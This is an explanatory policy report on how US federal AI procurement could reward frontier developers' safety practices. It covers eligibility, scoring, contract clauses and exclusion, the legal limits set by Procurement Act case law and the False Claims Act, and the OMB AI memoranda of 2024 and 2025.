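# Using federal procurement to reward frontier AI safety

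## What does it mean to reward AI safety through federal purchasing?

Federal procurement is how US government agencies buy goods and services from private companies. Those purchases now include the most capable AI models. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts on behalf of other agencies, added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its standing catalogue. The government can attach conditions to its purchases, and some AI policy groups want it to use those conditions to promote safety. Agencies would buy only from developers that take certain precautions against severe harm, or would favour those developers over others.

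Proposals of this kind differ mainly in what they would require of developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked the president in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) to reserve federal contracts for developers that had completed a government-designed evaluation and received approval before release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommended in *Frontier AI Auditing* that governments make independent safety audits part of their purchasing.

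The case for rewarding safety is that developers pay for it, while much of the benefit goes to people who never pay them. Safety practices are the steps a developer takes to prevent severe harm from its models: testing for dangerous capabilities, building safeguards, reporting incidents, and protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run. These take staff, computing power and time. Suppose a developer holds back a model for two months because it would give too much help to someone trying to make a pathogen. The developer bears the whole cost of the delay, and a less careful rival may take its customers. Most of the people it has protected from an epidemic will never pay it anything. Customers dislike scandals and want reliable products, so the market does reward some safety. But *From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 paper on regulating frontier AI, concluded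 that market incentives will probably push developers to invest too little in safety.

One remedy for this is a selective incentive, which is a benefit given only to those who comply with a shared standard or a penalty imposed only on those who don't. Federal business could serve as one because the government can withhold it from a particular company. The incentive works only if a developer that ignores the standard loses sales that a complying rival keeps. If agencies waive the standard whenever they want a particular model, or set it so low that every developer already meets it, federal contracts won't reward safety.

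The companies in question are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models. A purchasing rule would need a more precise definition. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes covering developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past twelve months, and frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. Its proposal counts affiliates together so that a company cannot avoid coverage by splitting itself up.

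Many of these companies have already published a safety framework, which describes the dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a set threshold. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI makes a typical commitment not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches that threshold when it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known threat. The commitment is fairly specific about the danger but much less so about the remedy, because OpenAI itself judges what counts as sufficient.

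### How the government buys AI

Several bodies write the rules. Congress passes the statutes that govern purchasing. The president directs agencies by executive order, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adds detail through memoranda. These memoranda bind agencies but affect vendors only through the contracts that agencies then write. The common rulebook is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which agencies supplement with their own rules. According to the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, the council that amends the FAR consists of OMB's procurement policy office, the Department of Defense, GSA and NASA.

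Formal changes to the FAR are slow, and agencies often do not wait for them. An agency can issue a class deviation, an authorised departure from its purchasing rules for a whole class of contracts. The current rewrite of the FAR began this way: agencies adopted the new text through temporary deviations in 2025, and OMB (2026) announced the first formal proposed rules only the following June. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA also used a class deviation for AI in October 2026. An agency can also write a requirement into a single solicitation, the document that invites bids. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, calls this "informal regulation by contract", since it takes no statute, regulation or government-wide clause. Such a requirement is quick to write, but it covers only the purchases of whoever wrote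 it, and the next official can drop it.

The sale itself can follow several routes, which sometimes overlap:

- An agency can sign a direct contract with a company. The Department of Veterans Affairs did this, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, to develop a tool that looks for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses.
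- It can order from the GSA Schedule, the catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts to which GSA added the three chatbots.
- It can buy through a reseller or a cloud platform. GSA's *Buy SI* page ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the label GSA now uses for AI) directs agencies to a reseller for its Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI offers. One such reseller, Carahsoft, handles ChatGPT.
- Some agencies, notably the Department of Defense, can sign an other transaction agreement, a flexible instrument mostly outside the FAR and often used for prototypes. In July 2025 the department signed such agreements with four leading AI companies.

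The purchasing route affects which conditions an agency can impose. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they had used an existing contract for an AI planning tool because a new one would have taken too long. Under the existing terms, they could not require the vendor to keep testing the tool after award. When an agency buys ChatGPT from a reseller such as Carahsoft, its contract is with Carahsoft, and a condition on "the vendor" may not reach OpenAI unless Carahsoft passes it down. A model developer can therefore face federal requirements without signing a federal contract. Tillipman points out that contractors may pass conditions down even when no rule requires it, because a contractor that must certify compliance has good reason to require the same of its suppliers.

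### Where a condition can attach

The government can take safety into account at four points in a purchase. The earliest is eligibility, which covers the requirements a vendor must meet before it can receive a contract. An agency can state a safety requirement in the solicitation as a pass/fail test. The contracting officer, the official with authority to sign the contract, may also be able to consider safety when deciding whether the company is fit to do business with. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) forbids any award without this finding of "responsibility". The Congressional Research Service's *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation* describes responsibility as an attribute of the contractor, as distinct from the price and quality of its bid. The standards in the FAR's *9.104-1 General standards* are broad, such as adequate finances and a satisfactory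 performance record, so a safety argument would have to fit within them.

When an agency compares bids, it can also give vendors a better rating for safety measures without requiring them. Tillipman thinks this softer form is often more powerful at first, because vendors adjust before anyone has announced a mandate, and a measure that every serious bidder has already adopted can easily become a minimum requirement.

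After awarding a contract, an agency can hold the vendor to safety requirements through contract clauses, which bind the vendor for as long as the contract runs. Clauses matter more for AI than for products like furniture. GAO found that agencies mostly buy AI as a continuing service, and the vendor may change the model several times while the agency is using it.

In exclusion, the harshest of the four, the government makes a finding against a company and shuts it out of some or all federal contracts. One form is the supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems.

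If the government required vendors of frontier AI to publish a safety framework and follow it, the effect would depend a good deal on where it attached the requirement.

| Point of attachment | What the vendor must show | What it loses if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | A published framework, in force when the agency makes the award | Any chance of the contract, however good or cheap its model |
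| Scoring of bids | A framework stronger than its rivals', for instance with outside audits | Points, though it can still win on price or quality |
| Contract clause | Records showing that it ran the tests and applied the safeguards it promised | Payment, or the contract itself; it may also face liability if it falsely certified compliance |
| Exclusion | A convincing answer to an official finding that it has broken or abandoned its framework | Federal business well beyond the contract on which the problem arose |

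It is easier to verify that a company has published a framework than that it follows one. Anyone can check publication in a minute, so it suits an eligibility test. Following the framework depends on what the company does over the next year or two, which nobody can verify on the day of the award. An eligibility test alone would therefore reward companies for publishing a framework, whether or not they follow it. A contract clause can cover later conduct, but enforcing it also hurts the agency, because terminating the contract takes the tool away from the agency's own staff, and a vendor whose model is hard to replace will know that.

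A thin framework also counts the same as a thorough one under a pass/fail test. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, nine set out conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Scoring could reward those differences if at least two vendors are competing and their bids are close enough for the points to affect who wins.

Requiring a developer to follow its own safety framework also gives it a reason to promise less, because it could lose a contract for breaking a promise. Companies write these frameworks and can revise them. All twelve in METR's comparison provide for updates, and Anthropic's was at version 2.2 in that comparison and at 3.1 in METR's later index, *Published company policies*. To reward safety much, the hypothetical requirement would need some minimum content set by someone other than the vendor.

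### Product, use and conduct

A purchasing condition can govern the product the vendor delivers, the agency's use of it, or the developer's conduct across its whole business. Most of the familiar conditions concern the product. GSA, for example, tells agencies that cloud providers must have, or be obtaining, authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. A condition on use falls mainly on officials, who might have to test a system before it helps decide who receives benefits, with the vendor supplying the documents they need. A condition on conduct covers how the developer trains, tests, secures and releases its models, including those it never sells to the government.

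For the model that could help a novice make a pathogen, a product condition would require the version delivered to the agency to refuse requests for that help. Under a use condition, the agency might restrict the model to staff who need it. Both conditions are sensible, but they do little to reduce the danger, because an attacker is unlikely to be working through a federal employee's account. The attacker would use the company's public chatbot or a stolen copy of the weights. To reduce those risks, the developer has to change what it does outside the contract.

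Some of the risk arises before there is a product to inspect. Brundage and colleagues argue that a model can cause harm even if its developer never deploys it externally, and that auditors should therefore examine internal use, information security and how a company makes safety decisions. OpenAI's framework similarly requires safeguards during development at its highest threshold, "Critical", whatever the company's plans for release. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 as evidence that serious security incidents can occur without a public release. The group also prefers rules aimed at developers because capabilities now come from a mixture of models, the software around them and computing power, so a rule that defines its target by a model's characteristics may soon be out of date.

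Product conditions might still indirectly change a developer's wider conduct. Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, observes that companies often extend the processes they build for federal work to their commercial business. That seems plausible for measures such as protecting model weights, where running one secure system may be cheaper than running two. It is less plausible for a safeguard that a developer can switch on for one customer and off for another. Google and xAI already sell agencies Gemini for Government and Grok for Government Teams, and a developer could meet a product condition in such an edition without changing its public service.

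Frontier safety mostly calls for conditions on developers' conduct, which are the hardest conditions for a buyer to manage. An agency can test a model it has bought, but using that model won't reveal whether the developer skipped an evaluation on a different one or who has access to the weights. To find out, the agency would need the company's internal records and people who can understand them. Officials at all five agencies GAO examined said limited access to technical experts already made AI hard to buy. Conduct conditions also reach well beyond the product being bought, and the law limits how far a purchasing requirement can extend beyond the purchase.

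## Can the law tie contract eligibility to a developer's safety practices?

Agencies have wide legal freedom to require safeguards in a model they are buying. They have weaker legal support for setting conditions on how a developer runs its whole business, and federal courts disagree about whether a president can impose such conditions without a specific act of Congress.

An agency can impose a safety condition one purchase at a time, under its statutory power to describe what it needs, or the president can order every agency to impose the same condition. A presidential order covers far more purchases but is much more likely to be challenged in court.

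### The president's procurement power

Such an order would rest on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act. Congress passed it after a commission found waste and poor management in the government's supply operations. Its stated purpose is to give the government an "economical and efficient system" for buying, and it lets the president "prescribe policies and directives" to carry it out. Presidents have used it for policies only loosely connected to buying.

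The leading case arose from President Carter's attempt to control inflation. In 1978 Carter set voluntary limits on wage and price rises across the economy and told agencies to make contractors certify that they were complying. A company that broke the limits could lose any contract worth more than $5 million and become ineligible for later ones. Labour unions sued, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against them in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). The court asked whether the programme had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency in government purchasing. It found that the limits would reduce what contractors charged the government, and that slower inflation would later make everything the government bought cheaper. These savings could outweigh the cost of occasionally turning away the lowest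 bidder. The judges added that they were not giving the president a "blank check".

*Kahn* is the closest precedent for a frontier safety condition. Carter's limits were voluntary and applied to a company's whole business, but a company that ignored them could lose its federal work. An agency could still keep a non-complying supplier if the product was essential to national security or public safety and the agency had no feasible alternative. Frontier developers would probably ask for the same exemption.

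To pass the *Kahn* test, a president would have to explain how careful developers save the government money or give it better service. The easiest argument is about service. An agency that subscribes to a model depends on the developer's future versions, and a thief who copies the weights can study them for ways to attack the agency's systems. A more ambitious argument is that careful developers make an AI-assisted epidemic less likely, and the government would bear much of the cost of an epidemic. This resembles the inflation argument the court accepted, although nobody can estimate the savings with much confidence.

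The D.C. Circuit later accepted a weaker connection in *UAW–Labor Employment and Training Corporation v. Chao* (2003). An order by President George W. Bush required contractors to post notices about workers' rights not to join a union or pay for some of its activities. The White House reasoned that workers who know their rights are more productive. The majority conceded that one could argue "with a straight face" that the order would have the opposite effect, but upheld it under *Kahn*'s "lenient standards".

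An order can pass this test and still conflict with another statute. President Clinton barred agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced lawful strikers, after a bill to outlaw the practice had failed in Congress. In *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck the order down because federal labour law left employers free to hire replacements. When the government asked for a rehearing, the court distinguished Clinton's order, which targeted collective bargaining, from Carter's programme, which had affected it only incidentally. The court also contrasted this kind of general policy with a city setting a deadline for ending a strike at its own taxi contractor, which is ordinary behaviour for a customer.

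A frontier safety condition would conflict with *Reich* if it took away a choice that Congress had protected by law. A general federal AI statute could therefore weaken a purchasing condition as easily as support it, depending on what the statute left developers free to do.

The vaccine cases are a more serious obstacle. In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to require Covid-19 vaccination for people who worked on federal contracts or shared a workplace with those who did. In *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit rejected the nexus test altogether because, in its view, the test wrongly turned the act's statement of purpose into a grant of power. The court asked instead whether the agencies had statutory authority to put the vaccination clause in their contracts. It held that agencies can set "specific, output-related standards" for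 what they buy, but that nothing in the act let all of them set health standards for contractors' staff regardless of the project. It also applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for powers of vast economic and political significance.

The Fifth and Sixth Circuits ruled against the mandate too. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that a broad reading would give the president transformative power over the economy without a clear statement from Congress, according to the law review article *The Common Law Powers of the Presidency*. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in April 2023, as the ABA Journal reported in *Creating circuit split, 9th Circuit rules Biden had power to require vaccines*. But Biden withdrew the order in May, and that December the Ninth Circuit vacated its own opinion as moot in *Mayes v. Biden*, so the government can no longer rely on it as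 precedent. The Supreme Court vacated three other vaccine judgments the same month, but none of the contractor rulings from the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits.

Later cases have not settled how broadly to read the president's procurement power. In November 2024, the Ninth Circuit held that a president could not set a minimum wage for contractors (Holland & Knight, 2024). The Fifth Circuit upheld the same minimum wage a few months later (Inside Government Contracts, *Fifth Circuit Adds New Wrinkle to Ongoing Fight Over Federal Contract Worker*, 2025). The Tenth Circuit had also upheld it, over a dissent by Judge Allison Eid, who thought the Procurement Act itself unconstitutional because it gives the president almost unlimited power (Wiley, *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape*, 2024). Even after the vaccine cases, most federal appeals courts still favored a broad reading, according to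 The Regulatory Review's *A Fresh Look at the President’s Procurement Power* (2024).

A dispute unrelated to AI is now testing the president's power under the Procurement Act. In March 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to make contractors disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion programmes that the administration considers discriminatory. Arnold & Porter's *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks, Litigation Possibilities Under DEI Executive Order* (2026) warned that the act's unsettled scope left the order open to challenge. A federal judge declined to block the order on October 14, as Wiessner (2026) reported in *US judge won’t block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*. According to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*, the judge did so because the challengers had not shown a likely violation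 of free speech. If higher courts uphold the president's power to issue this order, a later president could cite the decision to defend an AI safety condition.

### Limits in the purchasing statutes

Ordinary purchasing rules still apply when the president has valid authority. By statute, agencies must generally seek "full and open competition" and may include restrictive conditions only as far as their needs require or the law authorises. Extra requirements can make some companies ineligible, and a company that wants to bid can challenge a requirement as unduly restrictive through a bid protest, a formal complaint decided by GAO or the Court of Federal Claims. The agency must then show that it reasonably needs what it asked for.

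Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wants a chatbot to draft letters and requires bidders to get an outside audit of every frontier model they have trained. A small developer that cannot afford the audits files a protest. The department could defend requiring an audit of the model that will draft the letters, but it would find it much harder to justify audits of the developer's other models, which it would not use.

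An agency that cites an executive order may still have to explain how the order justifies its decision. The law firm Pillsbury describes a protest against a contract for Iron Mountain to scan tax filings. The agency had skipped competition, citing an executive order on digital payments to justify its urgency. The Court of Federal Claims sustained the protest because the agency had not adequately explained how the order made the contract urgent. The rule the agency broke governs GSA Schedule orders, including those for frontier chatbots.

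Scoring bidders on safety is easier to defend than making safety a requirement, because a low score does not disqualify anyone. But an official cannot mark a developer down for a poor safety record unless the solicitation lists safety as a factor. The Eleventh Circuit pointed to the statutory rule that an agency may award a contract only on the factors in its solicitation.

Congress has also told agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, so that the government does not pay to develop something already on the market. These purchases usually follow the vendor's commercial terms. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) cites the statute that limits the clauses an agency can add to those that implement laws or executive orders covering commercial purchases and those consistent with standard commercial practice. The limit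 is in the statute, although the trade associations, which filed the brief in support of Anthropic, have an obvious interest in keeping government terms few.

This limit means that an executive order would support a safety clause more firmly than an OMB memorandum alone. It also means that a requirement is easier to impose if companies already follow the practice voluntarily. At least a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, so an agency could plausibly call publication standard practice. It would have more trouble saying that about government approval before a model's release.

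An agency could also tie eligibility to safety practices through the "responsible contractor" standards, which also cover a company's integrity, technical skill and internal controls. The FAR has long allowed special standards for a particular purchase if the solicitation states them and they apply to every bidder. An agency could use one to require bidders to have staff who know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, because that bears on whether the company can do the job.

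The standards are less suited to judging a company's conduct in general. In 2014 President Obama ordered contracting officers to weigh bidders' violations of labour law. In 2016 a federal judge in Texas blocked most of the resulting rules, partly because they forced companies to disclose accusations that no court had decided. Congress cancelled the rules the following year. A contracting officer who rejected a developer over an unproven safety allegation would invite the same complaint. TechNet also cites a 1980 ruling that a contractor is entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the government labels it untrustworthy in a way that makes it lose business.

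Moving quickly can create a separate legal problem, because a purchasing rule with a significant effect outside the agency, or a significant cost to contractors, normally requires public comment before it takes effect. A class deviation lets officials act sooner, but a new requirement can then reach contractors before the public comments, as with the DEI order. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FAR Council Issues Deviation Implementing EO 14398*, the council issued a model deviation and told contracting officers to try to add the new clause to existing contracts by July 24, 2026. If a contractor refused, they were to consider terminating its contract. The council estimated that the clause could reach 640,000 contracts and subcontracts, according to the National Law Review, and said it intended to take public comment later.

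A coalition of states led by Maryland is suing, partly over the missing comment period, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Maryland v. Hegseth*. The administration has asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Feds Seek To Throw Out States' Challenge To DEI Contract EO*. A frontier safety clause would affect only a handful of developers, but it could cost each of them a lot, and any of them could make the same procedural argument.

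### Speech and retaliation

Nobody has a right to a federal contract, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Kahn*, but the government may not refuse or cancel one for an unconstitutional reason. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a trash hauler in Kansas lost a county contract after criticising the county's governing board. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation. A government can still win by showing that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its interests as a customer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking. The Court left open whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection.

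In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down Congress's requirement that organisations adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution to receive money for fighting HIV and AIDS abroad. The Court held that the government could decide which activities its money paid for, but could not use the money to control what an organisation said outside the funded programme. The case involved grants, but courts could well apply the same reasoning to contracts.

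Most safety practices, such as testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge or restricting access to its weights, are conduct rather than professions of belief, so they raise few problems of this kind. Safety frameworks raise more difficulty because they contain opinions about which dangers are serious and how much risk is acceptable. A contractual requirement to declare that a developer's models could cause a catastrophe would resemble the prostitution pledge. A requirement to report the results of a named test is easier to defend because those results are facts about a product. The D.C. Circuit observed in *Chao* that employers already have to display many notices of rights and risks, although the plaintiffs there had not made a separate First Amendment claim.

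TechNet argues more broadly that a model is itself an expressive product, and that the government compels speech if it forces a developer to change the model's message. This argument seems weak for an edition that an agency buys for its own staff, because the agency is deciding how its own tool should answer. It is stronger if the government demands the same changes in the public chatbot.

The reason for an exclusion matters as much as its effect. An agency may drop a developer for skipping a required test, but it may not use the skipped test as a pretext for punishing the developer's criticism of the president or its lobbying for stricter AI laws. Written criteria that apply to every vendor would help an honest agency defend itself against accusations of retaliation. Anthropic alleged retaliation, among other claims, in its dispute with the government, and a judge granted it a preliminary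 injunction in March 2026, according to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*.

### The cost of a false certification

The False Claims Act provides a strong remedy against a vendor that falsely says it has complied. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Private whistleblowers can bring the case and keep a share of the recovery. Mondaq's *DEI and FCA Liability* describes liability under the Act as the greatest enforcement risk in the DEI order.

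The whistleblower provision is particularly useful for AI safety because employees know things that an agency cannot see. A contract might require a developer to run a set of biological tests before each major update and to certify with each invoice that it has done so. If the developer skips the tests on one update to meet a launch date but sends the usual invoice, an engineer who knows can file a sealed complaint, and the Justice Department can take over the case. The government would have to prove that the certification was false, that the company knew this or acted with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the falsehood was material.

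Under the False Claims Act, something is material if it has a natural tendency to influence payment, or is capable of influencing it. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this a demanding standard. The government cannot meet it merely by labelling a requirement as a condition of payment. If an agency knows about a violation and keeps paying in full, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

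The DEI clause requires contractors to acknowledge in advance that compliance is material to the government's payment decisions (quoted in Morgan Lewis' *New Executive Order Targets Federal Contractor DEI Discrimination*, 2026). Schwabe's *DEI Executive Order Faces Constitutional Challenge in Federal Court* reports the challengers' argument that the Procurement Act gives the president no power to require this. Even if the acknowledgement is lawful, *Escobar* suggests that it would be evidence of materiality but not conclusive proof.

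An agency that cannot do without a model would therefore have a weaker case under the False Claims Act. If it discovers that the developer skipped promised tests but keeps paying because its staff need the model, the developer's lawyers will argue that the tests never mattered. The wording of the promise also matters. A certification that risks were "sufficiently minimized", to use OpenAI's phrase, would be much harder to prove false than a statement that the developer ran three named tests before a particular release.

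The size of the threat also depends on the contract price. Triple damages on a large contract would concern a developer's board. If a developer supplies its model almost free to win federal users, the government may have little loss to triple, and the deterrent would have to come mostly from the penalties for each claim.

### Three conditions of increasing reach

How these rules affect a safety condition depends on how far the condition extends beyond the purchase. The table below compares three conditions aimed at the same danger, a model that could help a novice make a pathogen.

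| Condition | Example | The government's best argument | The developer's best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in the delivered model | The agency's edition must refuse requests for help making a pathogen | An agency may specify how a product performs | Some staff, such as biodefence researchers, need the blocked answers |
| Tests on that model | The developer must test the model for dangerous biological knowledge and give the agency the results | A buyer may check what it is buying | The test has nothing to do with the agency's intended use |
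| A company-wide safety framework | The developer must adopt and follow a framework for all its frontier models | Careful developers are more reliable suppliers and cost the government less | The agency is regulating models it isn't buying |

Requiring safeguards in the delivered model is the legally safest option. An agency can ask for them without a presidential order, and even the Eleventh Circuit accepts standards for a product's output. If some staff need answers that the safeguards block, the agency can write an exception for those staff.

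Tests on the delivered model are nearly as legally safe. A tax office might struggle to explain why it needs a virology test, but a government-wide contract also covers health and security agencies, which have a clearer reason to ask for one. These tests can also benefit public safety more broadly. If the agency's edition runs on the same underlying model as the public chatbot, the results apply to both. The developer would then learn, or have to admit, something about a product that millions of other people use, even though the government asked only about its own purchase.

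A condition requiring a company-wide framework is the most vulnerable to legal challenge. It might well survive under *Kahn*, where the court upheld limits on the prices contractors charged all their customers. Under the Eleventh Circuit's approach, it would probably fail without new legislation. The government could argue that the vaccine mandate covered millions of workers on nearly every kind of contract, while this condition would apply to a few companies and one type of product. Developers would reply that control over how they build their most important technology is a power of vast economic significance, and that the government was claiming it through a purchase of office software.

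The government could narrow the dispute by tying the framework to the service it is buying. An agency has a good reason to care who can access the weights of the model it buys and how the developer checks each update before delivering it. The government would find it far harder to justify a say over a model it does not plan to buy. That would make the release approval that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed especially vulnerable, unless Congress authorised it.

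An act of Congress would remove most of these obstacles. Judges would no longer need to ask whether safety is closely enough connected to efficient purchasing, or whether Congress had spoken clearly. The competition rules already allow restrictions that the law authorises. The Eleventh Circuit gave examples of Congress setting such restrictions: the Clean Air Act bars contracts with companies that have criminally violated pollution standards, and a 2018 statute lets agencies refuse suppliers that fail certain cybersecurity qualifications. Congress could similarly tell agencies to buy frontier models only from developers that meet a stated safety standard.

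TechNet notes that federal law provides for a list of statutes that do not apply to commercial purchases, so Congress should state expressly that the new requirement does. The statute would also have to avoid requiring developers to endorse a particular view of AI risk. The Supreme Court struck down the anti-prostitution pledge that Congress had imposed on funding recipients in 2013, and such a requirement could fail for the same reason.

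## What did OMB's 2024 and 2025 memoranda ask of AI vendors?

In 2024, under President Biden, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued one memorandum on how agencies use AI and another on how they buy it. OMB replaced both on April 3, 2025, under President Trump. Under the 2024 buying rules, agencies had to get developers of general-purpose chatbots to provide the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The 2025 rules dropped that requirement but kept other requirements on testing and data. Neither version told agencies to favour a developer for building its models more safely.

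### Rules for agencies' own use of AI

OMB's first memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024, usually called M-24-10), covered AI that agencies built, used or bought, except in national security systems. Its strictest rules applied to "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, meaning tools whose output is a principal basis for decisions that affect people's safety or rights.

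By December 1, 2024, an agency had to adopt minimum practices for each such tool or stop using it. It had to assess the tool's likely impact, test it in realistic conditions, get a review from officials who had not developed it, and keep monitoring it. If the tool affected people's rights, the agency also had to check for discrimination and tell people when the tool contributed to a decision against them. OMB could extend the deadline by up to a year. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or unacceptably obstruct critical operations.

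These duties applied to the agency. If a veterans' hospital was using an untested diagnostic tool, the Department of Veterans Affairs had to test it or stop using it. The vendor might lose a customer, but it would not have broken any rule.

In M-24-10, OMB "encouraged" agencies to put risk-management requirements in contracts for generative AI, such as a duty to supply red-teaming results. It singled out "dual-use foundation models", the Biden administration's term for powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. But an agency could ignore this advice and still comply with the memorandum.

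### What a chatbot developer had to supply

OMB turned much of the advice into requirements in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18. The director signed it on September 24, and the White House announced its release on October 3 in *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024). According to a footnote, the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for contractors".

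M-24-18 did not apply to intelligence agencies, national security systems or common commercial products with minor AI features, such as a word processor that uses AI to correct spelling. It did apply to chatbots, and it had special rules for general-purpose generative AI that several parts of the government could use. Those rules covered models sold through the GSA Schedule and models that a vendor added to an existing cloud contract. According to the full text of the memorandum from OMB (2024), agencies had to include terms requiring the vendor to:

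- describe how it trained and evaluated the model, including the data, computing power and architecture it used;
- document its tests before and after deployment, its red-teaming results, any relevant tests by outsiders, and what it did about the problems they found;
- use best practices to prevent "toxic, false, illegal, violent, or otherwise harmful content", and explain the safeguards to the agency;
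- mark realistic AI-generated images, audio and video so that people could identify them.

The test documents had to be detailed enough for the agency to understand the technical basis for the conclusions and, where practicable, reproduce the results. Agencies could also count documents from the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, towards this requirement. So a developer that had already volunteered for government testing would have had less paperwork to prepare.

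The wording on severe risks was weaker. A vendor had to document whatever risks it had chosen to test, and agencies were supposed to decide which others to add. OMB "encouraged" agencies to cover nine categories, including "Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Information" and "Information Security Violations". The latter is broad enough to include help with hacking. An agency could leave out both and still comply.

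M-24-18 also did not specify which test results should rule out a purchase. If red-teamers found that a model gave a novice useful help with a pathogen, the developer could meet the documentation requirement by reporting the finding and whatever it had done in response. The agency could refuse to buy the model, or argue that the developer had not used best practices against harmful output, but OMB did not define those practices.

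For AI that affected rights or safety, agencies also had to include an incident-reporting term wherever practicable. The vendor needed a process for reporting serious incidents to the agency within 72 hours, or within a timely period based on their severity. OMB's examples included loss of life and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The term covered only incidents involving the system the agency had acquired. If someone used the developer's public chatbot to plan an attack, the developer might not have had to report it, even if the agency's version ran on the same model.

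The memorandum came closest to regulating development in its advice on model security. OMB suggested that agencies might request training logs, and said that vendors should document their training procedures where practicable. These records were meant to show that the delivered model was authentic and secure. A developer could satisfy an agency on that point without disclosing how it handled its other models.

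Agencies had to identify existing contracts involving safety-impacting or rights-impacting AI by November 1, 2024, and bring them into compliance by December 1. If an agency could not put the required practices in place, it had to stop using the AI. For other AI, including a chatbot for routine office work, M-24-18 applied to solicitations issued on or after March 23, 2025, 180 days after the memorandum was signed.

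### What changed in April 2025

OMB's 2025 memorandum on AI use, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), merged the two earlier categories into one, "high-impact AI". The test is still whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on matters such as rights, health or critical infrastructure. OMB listed fifteen kinds of use that it presumes are high-impact.

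One of the fifteen categories covers the transport, safety, design, development or use of "hazardous chemicals or biological agents". It applies to an agency's own use of AI. A federal laboratory that relies on a model to decide how to handle a virus would have to follow the minimum practices, but the category does not require the developer to stop members of the public from using the same model to make a virus. M-25-21 also lists outputs that make it easier for people to take intentional, harmful actions among the factors that can create risk, but OMB attached no duty for vendors to that factor.

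Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI. These practices required them to test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals and collect feedback. OMB kept the waivers and the duty to stop using AI that did not comply. It also exempted pilots of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer certified them.

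The companion memorandum on buying AI, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, applied to solicitations from September 30, 2025, and to contracts renewed or extended after that date. GSA's later AI contract clause cites it. The memorandum excludes the same intelligence and national security purchases as its predecessor. Agencies must secure the right to test an AI system regularly, and the vendor must give them the access and time to do so. An agency must run its independent tests on data it defines itself, which the vendor should not be able to see. If the agency lets the vendor do the testing, it must ask for results detailed enough to verify, where practicable.

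| Subject | 2024 memoranda | 2025 memoranda |
|---|---|---|
| AI under the strictest rules | Safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Agency's right to test during the contract | Required for AI under the strictest rules | Required for AI contracts generally |
| Sharing test results | Contracts must not stop agencies disclosing results | Contracts must not stop agencies disclosing results internally |
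| Red-teaming results for general-purpose models | Required | No requirement |
| Tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks | Encouraged | No mention |
| Incident reports, normally within 72 hours | Required where practicable for AI under the strictest rules | No requirement |
| Notice before the vendor adds AI features | Agencies should require it | Agencies should consider requiring it |
| Training commercial models on agency data | Contracts should prohibit it | Contracts should prohibit it without the agency's explicit consent |
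| Protection against dependence on one vendor | Required where relevant and practicable | Required, with similar terms |
| American AI | No stated preference | Policy to maximise use of AI developed and produced in the United States |

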